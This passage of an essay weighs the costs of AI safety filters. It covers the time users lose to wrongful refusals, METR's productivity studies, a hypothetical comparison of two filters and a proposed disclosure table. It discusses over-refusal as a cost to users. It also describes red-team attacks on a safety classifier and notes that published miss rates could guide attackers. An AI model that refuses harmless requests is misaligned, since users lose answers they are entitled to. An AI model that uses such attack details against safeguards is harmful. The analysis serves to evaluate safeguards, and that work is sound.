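METR considers even these results unreliable, and thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some developers declined to join because they didn't want to work without AI, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks where AI wasn't allowed. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant in the original trial described avoiding the risk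 of having to do important or daunting tasks without AI.

A trial of a safety filter could go wrong in the same way if security researchers submitted only work they expected the filter to allow. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to one condition for all their work. An AI service has an advantage because it can record all use of its product without asking people to choose tasks.

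### What is a lost answer worth?

One way to price a lost answer is to value the time a user spends finding it elsewhere. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (Herley, 2009) values users' time at twice the US minimum wage, or $14.50 an hour. At that rate, a six-minute search costs $1.45, and security advice that takes 180 million people an hour each year costs $2.6 billion a year.

Time saved can overstate the value gained, because people use AI for work they would not otherwise have bothered with. For example, a researcher may save a day on a dashboard that the project hardly needs. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question.

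The price a customer pays per request is easier to observe than the request's value to them. Price is usually a minimum estimate of that value, since people rarely buy what they think is worth less than its price, but subscribers pay nothing extra for one more request.

A third method is to ask what people would give up. The median respondent in METR's survey would have sacrificed 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR calls this weak evidence. Some people named more than their whole estimated salary, and much of the value of an employee's work goes to the employer. METR suggests making the choice real by taking away some respondents' access for a month. A lab could adapt this by paying users to accept a stricter filter and recording the lowest payment they would take.

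Which of two safeguards looks cheaper can depend on whose losses the lab counts. In a hypothetical example, filter A costs $1,000 a day to run and wrongly refuses 100 requests a day, while filter B costs $200 and wrongly refuses 2,000. Each wrong refusal costs the lab four cents and takes three minutes of the user's time, worth $1.50. Filter B is cheaper if the lab counts only its own losses, at $280 a day against $1,004, but filter A is cheaper if it also counts users' losses, at $1,154 against $3,280.

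| Cost per day | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's costs only | $1,004 | $280 |
| Lab's and users' costs | $1,154 | $3,280 |

Herley argued that counting users' time often turns the case for security advice into a case against it. If an attack affects 1% of users a year and takes ten hours of each victim's time, a precaution that takes every user more than about a second a day wastes more time than the attack. This reasoning works when the users who lose time to the precaution are also the ones the attack would harm. A filter against biological weapons mainly protects other people, so we can't conclude from its users' lost time alone that the filter isn't worth having.

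### A proposed reporting table

A lab could publish the results in a short table. The example below shows a proposed format. All its entries are invented, and the costs come from the classifier example used earlier to define realized cost.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison system | The version without the measure, or with an older one | Same model without the classifier |
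| Perspective | Whose losses count | The lab and its users |
| Denominator | Requests, sessions, tasks or users | Harmless requests, including an estimate of those never sent |
| Traffic | Where the data come from and whom they leave out | All chat users, including those who left |
| Period | Dates and classifier version | 1–30 June, version 2 |
| Coverage | Topics, products and languages | Biology and chemistry, all languages |
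| Cost components | Each loss and how the lab valued it | Per day: computing $200, weaker answers $480, unsent requests $500, reviewers $100 |
| Hardest-hit users | Rates for the groups most affected | 30% of biologists' requests sent to the fallback |
| Uncertainty | Ranges and the assumptions behind them | $830 to $5,780 a day, depending on the value of unsent requests |
| Realized protection | Harm prevented, separately from cost | 93 of 100 planted attacks blocked |

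Health economics has had a similar standard since 2013. *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards 2022 (CHEERS 2022) statement* (Husereau, Drummond and colleagues, 2022) lists 28 items, including the comparison, the perspective, the time horizon, how the researchers valued costs, and how results differ between groups. The proposed table borrows most of these. It adds the denominator, because AI companies report rates per request, session or task, and coverage, because they often change what their classifiers screen for. CHEERS also includes funding and conflicts of interest, which matter when a lab evaluates its own product. For a randomized trial, the lab should also state how many users it assigned, how many received the measure and how many it analysed, as CONSORT requires.

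A completed table could still contain poor estimates. Husereau and colleagues discourage using the CHEERS standard to score the quality of studies, and cite a check of 50 articles mentioning it, which found that only 42% had used it appropriately.

### Could disclosure help attackers or rivals?

Publishing some details would help attackers. They could use a miss rate for each type of attack to choose which to try first, and a topic with no false positives might be one that the classifier doesn't screen. Exact thresholds and examples of successful attacks would be even more dangerous to publish. But attackers would learn little from a total cost, or from the share of biologists' requests that go to a fallback, beyond what they could learn from a few test questions. Anthropic has already published both error rates for auto mode.

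If a lab published the costs of its safeguards in dollars, rivals could learn about its traffic and profit margins. The lab could instead publish the costs as percentages of the service's value, after a delay of a few months. Rivals can already discover much of a safeguard's drawbacks for users by buying the product and testing it.

An outside auditor with access to a lab's logs could check the remaining details in confidence, verify the lab's cost figures and release only the totals. Anthropic used a similar arrangement to test protection rather than cost when it hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack auto mode. Apollo shared some successful attacks so that Anthropic could strengthen the classifier, then tested it again with others that Anthropic never saw. Anthropic published the overall drop in the miss rate, from 12% to 7%, but not the attacks.
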